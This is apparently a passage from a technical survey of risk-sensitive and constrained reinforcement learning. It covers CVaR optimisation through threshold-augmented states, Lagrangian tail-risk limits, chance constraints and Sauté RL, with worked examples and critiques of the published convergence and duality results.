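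The agent faces the same choice after either first cost, so a policy without memory can only gamble with a fixed probability $p$. For a fixed threshold, the expected excess is linear in $p$. CVaR is the minimum of such lines over all thresholds, so it is concave in $p$ and lowest at $p=0$ or $p=1$. Randomising therefore cannot bring CVaR below 12.33, and a fair coin gives 12.67. Randomising does not replace memory here, although it helped at the fork, where the limit applied to the average cost.

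The threshold method finds the best policy without comparing whole policies. With threshold $z$ before the second step, the expected excess is $(4-z)_+$ for playing safe and $0.3\,(10-z)_++0.7\,(-z)_+$ for gambling. Gambling is better when $z$ is below $10/7$ (about 1.43), and playing safe is better when $z$ is between $10/7$ and 10. When $z$ is 10 or more, neither choice can exceed the threshold. The table applies this rule to four starting thresholds.

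| Starting threshold $\eta$ | After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 10 | Expected excess | $\eta$ + excess/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $z=0$, gamble | $z=-10$, gamble | 8 | 13.33 |
| 4 | $z=4$, play safe | $z=-6$, gamble | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | $z=10$, either | $z=0$, gamble | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 14 | $z=14$, either | $z=4$, play safe | 0 | 14 |

The minimum over all thresholds is at $\eta=4$, which is also the VaR of the best policy.

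After a first cost of 10, gambling is better than playing safe because it costs 3 on average rather than 4. Only the average matters at this point, because the run already belongs to the worst 60 per cent. Even if the gamble succeeds, the total of 10 is above the threshold of 4, so every further unit of cost adds a full unit to the excess. The same holds whenever costs cannot be negative and the threshold has fallen to zero or below. The policy then minimises the average remaining cost, regardless of its spread. In the example, this raises the highest possible total from 14 to 20. Someone who objects to that can choose an $\alpha$ below 0.375, for which playing safe after a first cost of 10 gives the lower CVaR.

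### Why the current state and threshold are enough

Split the total cost at some step into the part already incurred, $K$, and the part still to come, $F$. The excess is

$$(K+F-\eta)_+=(F-z)_+,\qquad z=\eta-K.$$

The past affects the final charge only through $z$, and by the Markov property it affects future costs only through $s$. Two runs that reach the same pair by different paths therefore have the same available actions and the same distribution of future outcomes for each action, so one action is best for both. Bäuerle and Ott prove by induction on the number of steps that no policy using the full history has a lower expected excess than the best policy on pairs. That policy does not need to randomise. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* gives a direct proof for runs of fixed length. Bäuerle and Ott assume bounded costs, a compact set of actions in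 each state and a mild continuity condition to guarantee that a best policy exists. Models with finitely many states and actions and bounded costs satisfy all three.

With a discount factor, the update becomes $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the threshold to the units of the next step, because a cost of 1 at the next step counts as only $\gamma$ at the present step. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, a threshold of 10 and a cost of 1 give a new threshold of 10. Bäuerle and Ott also treat runs that never end. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, stopping the calculation after $n$ steps changes the lowest expected excess by at most $\gamma^n c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and costs of at most 10, calculating 100 steps gives the lowest expected excess to within 0.003.

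The threshold must fall by the cost that actually occurred. In many models the cost depends on where an action leads, and a common simplification replaces it with its average for each state and action. This is harmless when the objective is an average, but Ma and Yu (2019), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it gives wrong values for risk-sensitive objectives. In the two-step example, the simplification turns the first cost into a sure 5 and the gamble into a sure 3. Always gambling then appears to have a CVaR of 8 instead of its true 12.5, and gambling looks better than playing safe after either first cost. Ma and Yu avoid the error by including the latest transition in the state, which makes the cost a fixed function of the enlarged state and keeps the distribution of the total the same. They illustrate the difference with an inventory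 problem, using VaR as the risk measure.

### Searching for the starting threshold

The inner problem is standard, but the search over $\eta$ can be difficult. In the example, the quantity to minimise rises with a slope of 0.75 between thresholds of 10 and 11.43, then with a slope of 0.17 up to 14. The slope falls because the best action after a first cost of 10 changes from gambling to playing safe. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so this function is not convex. In other problems, a search that only moves downhill could therefore stop at a local minimum.

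Bäuerle and Ott point out that each evaluation of this function requires solving an MDP. They show that moving the threshold by one unit changes the function by at most $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$, so a sufficiently fine grid of thresholds gets close to the minimum. At $\alpha=0.05$ this bound is 21, and a grid with spacing 0.01 comes within about 0.1 of the minimum. Storing $W_t$ for a whole grid of thresholds lets one backward pass solve all the inner problems.

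In Bäuerle and Ott's numerical example, a gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, each of which she wins with probability 0.8. Before each game she decides how much to bet. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policy for twelve risk levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. To maximise her average final capital over the worst 87.7 per cent of runs, she should bet everything every time, which leaves her with nothing in about two thirds of runs and 160 in the rest. For the worst 2.5 per cent, she should never bet. For the worst 50.8 per cent, the best policy gives an average of 12.31 in those runs, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for always betting everything.

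A decision maker can also skip the search and set the cost level beyond which losses matter. Bäuerle and Ott suggest this as a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR, since a policy that keeps its starting threshold avoids the reversal in the corridor example.

### From CVaR to other measures

The same construction works for any OCE if the final charge $(-z_T)_+/\alpha$ is replaced with $g(-z_T)$. Wang and colleagues prove that for some starting threshold, the best ordinary policy on the augmented state achieves the best possible OCE. A learner can therefore use existing algorithms for average reward. It also has nothing more to learn about the environment, because the threshold's update is a known subtraction.

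They build two general methods on this result:

- The optimistic method uses an algorithm that deliberately overestimates values it is unsure of, which encourages exploration. In each round it starts from the threshold that looks best under these estimates. Bounds on the reward lost during learning carry over, multiplied by at most $1/\alpha$ for CVaR.
- The policy-gradient method improves the policy in small steps. Such algorithms do not seek out unfamiliar situations by themselves, so Wang and colleagues start training from thresholds drawn evenly from a finite list of possible totals. Their guarantees for this method therefore assume that a run's total can take only finitely many values.

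They tested both on a problem much like the two-step example, but with rewards. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then takes either a sure 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75. To maximise the average return of the worst quarter of runs, it should gamble after 0 and take the sure reward after 1. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, and higher values are better throughout.

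| Objective | Best memoryless policy | Optimistic method | Policy-gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst quarter | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average of the worst half | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Entropic, $\beta=1$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Entropic, $\beta=2$ | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The extra state variable helps with every objective except entropic risk, for which a memoryless policy is already optimal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks, three policy-gradient algorithms also reached the best value for the worst quarter of outcomes, 0.75. The algorithms tended to settle first on a memoryless policy, after about 2,000 training steps, and found the better one only after about 8,000. On a larger task, someone could easily mistake such a plateau for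 the end of training.

Another approach learns the whole distribution of future returns. Many risk-sensitive agents that do this choose, at each step, the action whose future returns have the best CVaR. Wang and colleagues warn that this rule does not correspond to any Bellman equation and can fail to converge. The two-step example shows the problem. The gamble has a CVaR of $0.3\times10/0.6=5$ and the safe action has a CVaR of 4, so the agent takes the safe action after either first cost, and its total cost has a CVaR of 12.33.

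*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total of past rewards, called the stock, to the state. The recursion stores a distribution of future returns for each state and stock, and the agent judges an action by the distribution of the stock and future returns together. The method can also optimise objectives other than CVaR, such as keeping a total close to a target. The paper also combines the method with DQN, a standard deep learning agent.

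Optimising CVaR still requires a threshold, even with the stock. Adding 10 to every outcome raises the CVaR of both actions by 10, so their order stays the same and an agent that compares CVaRs still chooses the safe action. The recursion needs an objective for which the best choice in each branch is also best for the mixture of branches, which is true of expected excess over a fixed threshold but not of CVaR.

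Other methods rewrite the CVaR of the total as a chain of CVaRs whose risk level changes from step to step, and put that risk level in the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses, from 2023 and 2025, which found that this decomposition optimises the wrong objective and does not recover the best policy. The fixed threshold is therefore the safer basis for an algorithm.

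### Charging the excess as it arises

The original construction has a practical weakness, because all feedback arrives at the end of the run. If a robot drives through a hazard at step 3 of 500, it receives the penalty 497 steps later and has to work out which action caused it. If the run never ends, the robot never receives the penalty.

The equations show the same problem. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience, usually starts from a table of zeros. Since no step carries a penalty, each update replaces a zero with another zero. Muni and colleagues prove that for discounted runs that never end, zero is the only bounded solution of the original Bellman equation, but the correct solution grows without limit as the threshold becomes more negative. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence guarantee applies only within a class of functions with this growth,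 and it is unclear how to keep a neural network inside that class.

Muni and colleagues solve both problems by charging, at each step, the amount by which the excess has just grown. In terms of costs, the charge is

$$h_t=(c_t-z_t)_+-(-z_t)_+.$$

When costs are never negative, a cost that fits within the remaining threshold brings no penalty, a cost that crosses the threshold is penalised only for the part beyond it, and every later cost is penalised in full. In the two-step example with $\eta=4$, a first cost of 10 brings a penalty of 6 and leaves $z=-6$. If the agent then gambles and loses, it receives a further penalty of 10. The penalties sum to 16, the amount by which the total cost of 20 exceeds 4, but the agent receives the first 6 straight away.

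The charges always add up correctly because each step's excess cancels against the next:

$$\sum_t h_t=(C-\eta)_+-(-\eta)_+.$$

The last term depends only on the starting threshold, so it does not affect which policy is best for that threshold, and the outer search adds it back. With discounting, rescaling the threshold produces the same cancellation. Muni and colleagues give an example run with $\gamma=0.5$, a starting threshold of 0 and rewards of 1, −3 and 1. The new rewards are 0, −1 and 1, so the last reward offsets part of the earlier penalty. Their discounted sum is −0.25, the same as that of the original rewards.

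If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the new values lie between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and thresholds outside that range can be moved to its nearest end without any loss. The new Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point, including a table of zeros.

An implementation can still only use a finite grid of thresholds. When all rewards have the same sign, always rounding the threshold in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and always rounding it in the other gives an upper bound. With grid spacing $\Delta$, each bound is within $\gamma\Delta/\big((1-\gamma)\alpha\big)$ of the true value, so a smaller $\alpha$ requires a finer grid for the same guarantee.

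The Q-learning version also uses data efficiently. The threshold does not affect how the environment responds, so after one observed transition the algorithm can calculate what would have happened from every threshold on the grid and update all their value estimates. One training run gives policies for all risk levels, which differ only in their starting thresholds. The algorithm converges to the solution on the grid if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

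Muni and colleagues tested the method on a four-by-five grid in which a robot must reach a goal without entering craters. Each step costs 1 unit of fuel and being in a crater costs 10. The robot fails to move as intended a quarter of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. They used 5,000 thresholds, trained the Q-learning agent for 75,000 episodes with ten random seeds, and ran each resulting policy 10,000 times at risk levels from 0.01 to 1. For comparison, they calculated policies directly from the known transition probabilities.

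At small $\alpha$, both the learned and the calculated policies had better CVaR than a policy trained for average return, and they entered craters less often as $\alpha$ fell. The learned values converged to the calculated ones after about 50,000 training iterations. The two methods differed most for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The learned results also varied more between seeds in this range.

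The theoretical error bound is loose in this test. The thresholds are about 0.044 apart, so the bound is about 8 at $\alpha=0.05$ and about 40 at $\alpha=0.01$, for returns between −100 and 0. In the experiment, the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer. The comparison does not include a learner that receives its penalty at the end of the run, so it shows that the new method works but not how much faster it learns. The test also covers only a problem small enough to solve with tables. Muni and colleagues expect neural networks to remove the need for a grid, but they have not tested this.

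### When the rewards are themselves estimates

All these methods update the threshold with a reward or cost that the agent observes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the construction to rewards learned from human judgements, so the agent updates its threshold with estimated rewards. After each run, someone says whether it was better than a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse a limited number of these answers. A mistake about the worst runs is especially harmful, because CVaR can give them up to $1/\alpha$ times their normal weight.

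Ni and Lai give less weight to answers about reward features the agent still knows little about, since a false answer does most damage there. They tested this on a two-step problem with nine possible first actions, 6,000 runs, 20 reversed answers and $\alpha=0.2$. When the agent knew the transition probabilities, its average total loss of CVaR during learning, relative to the best policy, was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. The same method without the weighting lost between 5,367 and 5,505. A method that ignored corruption sometimes lost less, but with 80 reversed answers its confidence region failed to contain the true reward in all ten trials.

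## Adding limits on tail risk

A robot trained only to minimise the CVaR of its hazard time can succeed by standing still. In most tasks the average return remains the objective, and the CVaR is a limit:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d.$$

Chow and colleagues developed early learning algorithms for this problem. These algorithms combine the threshold from the previous section with a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

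### A threshold and a multiplier together

The CVaR formula turns the limit into one on an average, with the threshold $\eta$ chosen alongside the policy:

$$\max_{\pi,\eta} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\le d.$$

The two problems have the same best policies. If a policy meets the CVaR limit, setting $\eta$ to its VaR satisfies the new constraint. Conversely, CVaR is the smallest value that the left-hand side can take, so any $\eta$ that satisfies the constraint proves that the policy is within the limit. Pricing the constraint gives the Lagrangian

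$$L(\pi,\eta,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\Big(\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]-d\Big).$$

For fixed $\eta$ and $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP on pairs $(s,z)$. As before, the threshold variable $z$ starts at $\eta$ and falls with each cost. The agent receives its usual reward at every step and a penalty of $\lambda(-z_T)_+/\alpha$ at the end.

The simplest algorithm generates a batch of runs with the current policy and then changes three things:

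- The threshold rises if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs cost at least $\eta$, and falls if fewer do. For a fixed policy it settles at the VaR.
- The policy takes a gradient step that increases the average of the return minus $\lambda(C-\eta)_+/\alpha$.
- The multiplier rises if the estimated left-hand side of the constraint exceeds $d$. Otherwise it falls, though never below zero.

The threshold changes fastest and the multiplier slowest. All the step sizes shrink over time, and each slower one becomes negligible relative to the next faster one. Chow and colleagues can therefore treat the policy and multiplier as constant while the threshold settles, and the multiplier as constant while the policy settles. They prove that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum, meaning that no nearby policy within the limit has a higher return. They assume finitely many states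 and actions, a maximum run length, and the existence of a policy whose tail risk is strictly below the limit.

In this first algorithm, the policy depends only on $s$. A second algorithm gives the policy both $s$ and $z$, and learns value estimates so that it can update during a run. Its convergence proof also assumes that the error of the value estimates vanishes and that the training data come from the discounted occupancy measure. An agent that follows its policy produces a different mix of states, and Chow and colleagues leave a proof for that kind of data to future work.

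The two-step example of the previous section shows why the policy needs $z$. Suppose that gambling earns a reward of 1, playing safe earns nothing, and the worst 60 per cent of runs must have an average cost of at most 12. No memoryless policy meets this limit, because the lowest CVaR without memory is 12.33. A policy that gambles only after a first cost of 10 has a CVaR of 11.5 and an average return of 0.5. If it also gambles with probability $p$ after a first cost of 0, its average return is $(1+p)/2$ and its CVaR is $11.5+1.5p$ for $p$ up to 2/3. The largest $p$ within the limit is 1/3, which gives an average return of 0.667.

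### The early experiments

Chow and colleagues first tested the algorithms on a purchasing problem. The price starts at 1, and in each period it doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The buyer can accept the price or pay 0.1 per period to wait, for up to 20 periods. The task is to minimise the average discounted cost while keeping the CVaR of the discounted cost, or its VaR in the chance-constrained versions, at or below 3 for $\alpha=0.05$. The table gives results from 10,000 runs of each trained policy.

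| Algorithm | Limit | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sees $s$ only | None | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy sees $s$ only | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy sees $s$ only | VaR | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| Policy sees $s$ and $z$ | None | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Policy sees $s$ and $z$, threshold updated after each run | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Policy sees $s$ and $z$, threshold updated at each step | CVaR | 1.33 | 2.15 |
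| Policy sees $s$ and $z$ | VaR | 1.82 | 4.01 |

The policies that received the threshold as an input met the CVaR limit at a much lower mean cost. The learning algorithms also differed in other ways, so memory may not explain all of the improvement. The last policy's VaR of 2.3 was within its limit, even though its CVaR was 4.01.

All the policies trained with a CVaR limit had a CVaR far below it, although taking more tail risk within the limit could have reduced their mean cost. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima.

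Their second test used a simulator of an advertising system, built from a large company's website data. Each algorithm chose one of four classes of advertisement at each of 15 steps, and the worst 5 per cent of users had to produce at least 0.12 discounted clicks on average. Without the limit, the two algorithms averaged 0.396 and 0.581 clicks per user, and 0.037 and 0 among the worst 5 per cent. With it, the worst-case averages rose to 0.126 and 0.137, but the overall averages fell to 0.287 and 0.253, a drop of more than half for the second algorithm.

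### Why a correct price may not exist

The proof of strong duality for limits on average cost uses the fact that choosing randomly between two policies gives the weighted average of their costs. This does not hold for CVaR. In the two-step example, always gambling has a return of 1 and a CVaR of 12.5, while gambling only after a first cost of 10 has a return of 0.5 and a CVaR of 11.5. Choosing between these policies with a fair coin gives a return of 0.75, halfway between the two, but a CVaR of 12.25, which is above the halfway value of 12.

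A mixture of two policies that each meet a CVaR limit can break the limit, because CVaR is concave in the occupancy measure. If the state includes the cost so far, the expected excess over a fixed threshold is linear in that measure, and CVaR is the minimum of many such linear functions, one for each threshold.

This leaves a gap between the best permitted return and the bound from the dual problem. With multiplier $\lambda$, always gambling scores $1-0.5\lambda$ and the careful policy scores $0.5+0.5\lambda$. The larger of the two scores is lowest at $\lambda=0.5$, where both equal 0.75. The best permitted return is only 0.667, so no multiplier makes the best permitted policy optimal. The Slater condition holds, because the careful policy meets the limit with 0.5 to spare, but it does not close the gap.

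Fixing the threshold $\eta$ before choosing the Lagrange multiplier closes the gap. With $\eta=4$, the constraint is again linear in the occupancy measure, the correct multiplier is 1/3, and the bound is exactly 0.667.

Lee and colleagues criticise Chow and colleagues for showing no meaningful relation between the relaxed problem and the original one. The criticism is correct about global optima, because the convergence theorem does not bound how far a local optimum falls short of the best permitted return, but it goes too far for local optima. In the example, the best permitted policy, with $\eta=4$ and $\lambda=1/3$, is a local solution of the relaxed problem, which is the kind of point the theorem describes. It is not a global solution, because always gambling with $\eta=10$ scores 0.83 at the same $\lambda$.

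The gap also affects the remedy Chow and colleagues suggest for unused allowance, which is to mix the constrained and unconstrained policies until the CVaR reaches the limit. Such a mixture exists because CVaR changes continuously with the weights. But choosing the weights by interpolating between the two policies' CVaRs can give the riskier policy too much weight. In the example, it gives that policy a weight of 1/2, but the limit allows only 1/3.

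### Searching over thresholds in an outer problem

In 2024 Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, split the task into two levels. The inner problem finds the best policy for given thresholds, and the outer problem finds the best thresholds. Their method covers spectral risk measures, which take a weighted average of the possible costs:

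$$\mathcal R_\sigma(C)=\int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du.$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost level that a share $u$ of runs do not exceed. The weight $\sigma(u)$ never decreases as $u$ grows, and it averages 1. For CVaR, the weight is 0 for the lowest-cost $1-\alpha$ of runs and $1/\alpha$ for the rest. Other choices of $\sigma$ give even more weight to the highest-cost runs within the tail.

Optimizing with a general weight function would require a search over functions, so Kim and colleagues approximate it with a step function of $M$ levels, which needs only $M-1$ thresholds. CVaR's weight function is already a step function with one threshold. For other measures, the approximation error is at most $c_{\max}\,\sigma(1)/\big((1-\gamma)M\big)$. With costs of at most 1 per step, $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma(1)=4$ and forty levels, the error is at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

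The augmented state contains the discounted cost so far, converted to the units of the current step, and the current discount $\gamma^t$. The policy can use these two numbers to compute its distance from any number of thresholds.

With the thresholds fixed, each limit applies to the average of a function of the total cost, so the mixing argument works. The inner algorithm improves the return while the policy meets every limit and switches to reducing the relevant costs when the policy breaks one. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best policy for the given thresholds if it stores a separate value for every augmented state and action, some policy satisfies every limit with a margin, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

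They also bound the speed of convergence. For a version with a fixed step size, the average shortfall in return and the average violation after $T$ updates are at most $C/((1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt T)$, where the constant $C$ is at least 20. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, and the bound drops below 100 only after at least 400 million updates. The result shows that the method converges, but gives little indication of how long training takes in practice.

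The outer problem is harder because it may not be convex. In the two-step example, a threshold of 4 permits a return of 0.667 and a threshold of 5 permits 0.633. No policy satisfies the constraint if the threshold is below 3.25 or above 7. Testing every combination on a grid would work here, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of thresholds and limits.

Kim and colleagues therefore train a sampler, which is a probability distribution over thresholds. Each choice's score is the return of its current policy, minus a large penalty for any violation. Scores accumulate from round to round, and training shifts probability towards the choices with higher totals. Once the policies have converged, the gap in total score between the best thresholds and any other choice grows without limit, so the probability of the other choices falls to zero. The proof assumes a finite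 set of possible thresholds.

Together, the two results guarantee convergence to a globally optimal policy for the problem with a staircase weight function and a finite set of thresholds. Chow and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum. In practice, one neural network represents all the policies by taking the thresholds as an input, so both levels can learn at the same time.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with five others under CVaR limits on the worst 25 per cent of runs, with five random seeds. In four navigation tasks, a simulated point or car had to reach goals or press buttons without hitting obstacles, at a limit corresponding to a cost of 0.025 per step. In two further tasks, two-legged and four-legged robots had to track a target velocity under three limits at once:

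- Tilting by more than 15 degrees, limited to 0.025 per step.
- Letting the body sink below a set height, also limited to 0.025 per step.
- Mistimed foot contacts, limited to 0.4 per step.

Their method earned the highest reward among those that met the limits in all six tasks. One competitor earned more on the navigation tasks but exceeded the limit. That competitor averages the risk of future costs over the states the robot visits, which understated the risk of the whole run. Their method took 9 hours 52 minutes to train on the task of steering the point robot to goals, while the other methods took between 4 hours 44 minutes and 14 hours 18 minutes.

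Kim and colleagues suggest that the guarantee of optimality explains these results, but their experiments cannot show this because they don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires tables instead of neural networks, and it requires the added variables as inputs to the policy. They used neural networks and removed those variables from the inputs to make the comparison fair. The experiments therefore support the training procedure but not the benefit of the augmented state.

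Another test compared three risk measures. With each one, giving more weight to high-cost runs reduced both the cost per step and the reward. Over 500 runs of each trained policy, CVaR had the widest gap between the median and 99th percentile cost. The other two had narrower gaps because their weights increase with a run's cost, while CVaR weights the whole tail equally.

### Limiting the risk of single steps

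Lee and colleagues instead limit the risk at each step, so they don't need to track a running total of costs, but a run's total cost can still be very high.

Here too the threshold must come before the price. Lee and colleagues solve

$$\max_\eta\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ L(\pi,\eta,\lambda),$$

where $L$ now contains the step-level risk. They prove that this has the same value as the original problem if the best threshold lies in an interval of thresholds, at each of which some policy meets the limit with room to spare. With neural networks, the loss has the same form of bound as for limits on average cost.

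Full strong duality, with the threshold and the policy both chosen after the Lagrange multiplier, can fail even in a problem with a single state, which answers their open question. Suppose one action has reward 1 and cost 1, the other has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost over the worst half of steps may be at most 0.5. An agent that takes the first action in a share $q$ of steps has a step-level CVaR of $2q$, up to a maximum of 1. The limit therefore allows $q$ up to 0.25, for a reward of at most 0.25 per step. With multiplier $\lambda$, never taking the first action scores $0.5\lambda$ and always taking it scores $1-0.5\lambda$, so the lowest upper bound on the reward is 0.5, at $\lambda=1$. This is twice the best permitted reward. Fixing the threshold at 0 turns the limit into $2q\le0.5$, and the gap vanishes.

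The algorithm trains a policy for the current threshold and penalty weight, runs it, and then updates both values with a small gradient step. Lee and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the threshold bring almost no improvement, but the threshold there may not be the best one. The exactness result therefore applies to the reformulated problem and does not guarantee that the algorithm solves it.

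When the measurements are noisy, the bound on the number of rounds grows as the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 256. Each round includes training a policy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that training takes a long time and that the step sizes need tuning.

Their experiments used PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, to train simulated robots with random noise added to every action. The table compares the method with PPO trained for reward alone on four navigation tasks. Each result is an average over the last ten evaluation episodes.

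| Task | Training steps | Cost, reward only | Cost, risk limit | Reward, reward only | Reward, risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 5 million | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 5 million | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 10 million | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 5 million | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method removed all recorded cost, but on the button task it also removed about 90 per cent of the reward. Ten episodes are too few to rule out rare failures, because a policy that incurs a cost in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6 per cent chance of incurring none in ten.

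The navigation tasks also provide little evidence about tail risk, because each step has a cost of either 0 or 1. As in the example with one state, the step-level CVaR is the share of steps with cost 1 divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting it to $c$, for $c$ below 1, is therefore the same as limiting the average cost per step to $\alpha c$. An ordinary constrained algorithm with that stricter limit would be solving the same problem, but Lee and colleagues did not include one in this table.

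Their tests with limits on speed are more informative because speed varies continuously. As the CVaR formula predicts, the threshold settled at the speed that the robot exceeded in a fraction $\alpha$ of steps, measured over 100 episodes after training. The multiplier also levelled off, though both values kept oscillating slightly.

### Recording the first violation

Chance constraints do not have the duality gap of CVaR limits. Their threshold is fixed at the budget rather than minimised over, and the probability of exceeding a fixed budget is linear when policies are mixed. For these constraints, Chow and colleagues start $z$ at the budget and apply a fixed penalty $\lambda$ at the end of any run in which $z$ has fallen to zero or below. As with CVaR, the penalty is never applied if the run never ends.

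Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, solve this with two yes/no variables. They require a system to stay in a safe set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The first variable, $\xi_t$, is 1 as long as the run has never left the safe set. The second, $\psi_t$, is 1 only at the step of the first violation:

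$$\xi_{t+1}=\xi_t\,\mathbf 1\{s_{t+1}\text{ is safe}\},\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\xi_t-\xi_{t+1}.$$

If a run is safe for two steps, unsafe at the third, safe at the fourth and unsafe again at the fifth, $\xi$ takes the values 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and $\psi$ takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The sum of $\psi$ is 1 for any run that ever fails and 0 for any other run. Its average is therefore the probability of failure, and the chance constraint becomes

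$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\psi_t\Big]\le\alpha.$$

This is an ordinary limit on expected cost. To limit the probability that total hazard time ever exceeds 25, one can add the remaining budget to the state and define the safe set as the states where that budget is not negative.

Some earlier methods add up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. This sum never underestimates the probability of failure, but it can overestimate it because it counts a run once for every unsafe step. If a tenth of runs are unsafe at all ten steps and the rest are always safe, the sum is 1 while the true probability of failure is 0.1. Other methods already used $\xi$ for runs of fixed length, where its final value is enough to tell whether the run failed. The variable $\psi$ extends this approach to runs that never end.

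A third added variable records the current discount $\gamma^t$, which matters because the discount applies to the reward but not to the probability of failure.

Some systems cannot meet such a limit over an unlimited time. If the probability of failure is a constant 0.001 per step, 63 per cent of runs fail within 1,000 steps, and eventually all of them do. To meet the limit, the probability of a first failure at each step must fall quickly enough that its sum over all steps stays below $\alpha$. Cordiano and colleagues show that this is possible even when disturbances have no maximum size, for example when they shrink as the system approaches its target.

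They prove strong duality under the Slater condition by allowing a random choice between two policies at the start of a run. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for a given first-failure penalty and adjusting the penalty according to the measured probability of failure. The correct penalty depends on the starting state. To avoid a separate training run for each start, they train neural networks that take the penalty as an input, then choose the penalty after training. They tested this on a simulated unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle in at least 90 per cent of runs. Training covered nine penalties from 0 to 400, and the correct penalty was below 400 for every starting position they tried.

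Cordiano and colleagues also state that the algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but they may not. Suppose that the short way at the fork leads to failure in 20 per cent of runs, the detour never fails, and the limit is 10 per cent. As the penalty for failure approaches its correct value of 30, the algorithm keeps switching between the two routes, so the failure probability jumps between 0 and 20 per cent. The best policy is again to choose between the routes by a coin toss, and no deterministic policy within the limit earns as much reward.

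The method also shares the weakness of other chance constraints, since the best policy ignores safety after the first violation.

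## Enforcing a limit on every run with a remaining-budget state

An almost-sure constraint permits no violations, so there is no need to consider what a policy does after one. Sootla and colleagues enforce such a constraint with Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), which adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget is negative.

### Tracking what is left

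The remaining budget starts at $d$ and follows

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},\qquad z_0=d,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The threshold variable for CVaR follows the same update, but its starting value has to come from a search. Here the starting value is the budget itself, and there is no multiplier to adjust.

Costs are never negative, so a run that goes over budget cannot recover. Limiting the total is therefore the same as requiring $z_t\ge0$ at every step, and a rule that looks only at the current pair $(s,z)$ can enforce it. In terms of rewards, the rule is

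$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)&\text{if }z\ge0,\\-n&\text{if }z<0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and a run incurs costs of 3, 0, 4 and 5.

| Cost | Remaining budget, no discount | Remaining budget, $\gamma_c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.78 |
| 0 | 7 | 8.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.16 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.18 |

The run's total cost is 12 without discounting, which breaks the limit, but 9.885 with discounting, which satisfies it. The discounted budget grows during the zero-cost second step because later costs count for less. An agent could exploit this by waiting until the budget is large enough to enter the hazard zone, which makes no sense for a limit on fuel or hazard time. Sootla and colleagues did not discount costs in their own Sauté RL experiments.

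The rule checks the budget before subtracting the current cost, so the penalty starts one step after the violation. This delay is harmless if runs never end. In a run of fixed length, a violation at the last step would go unpenalized unless the program checks the updated budget instead.

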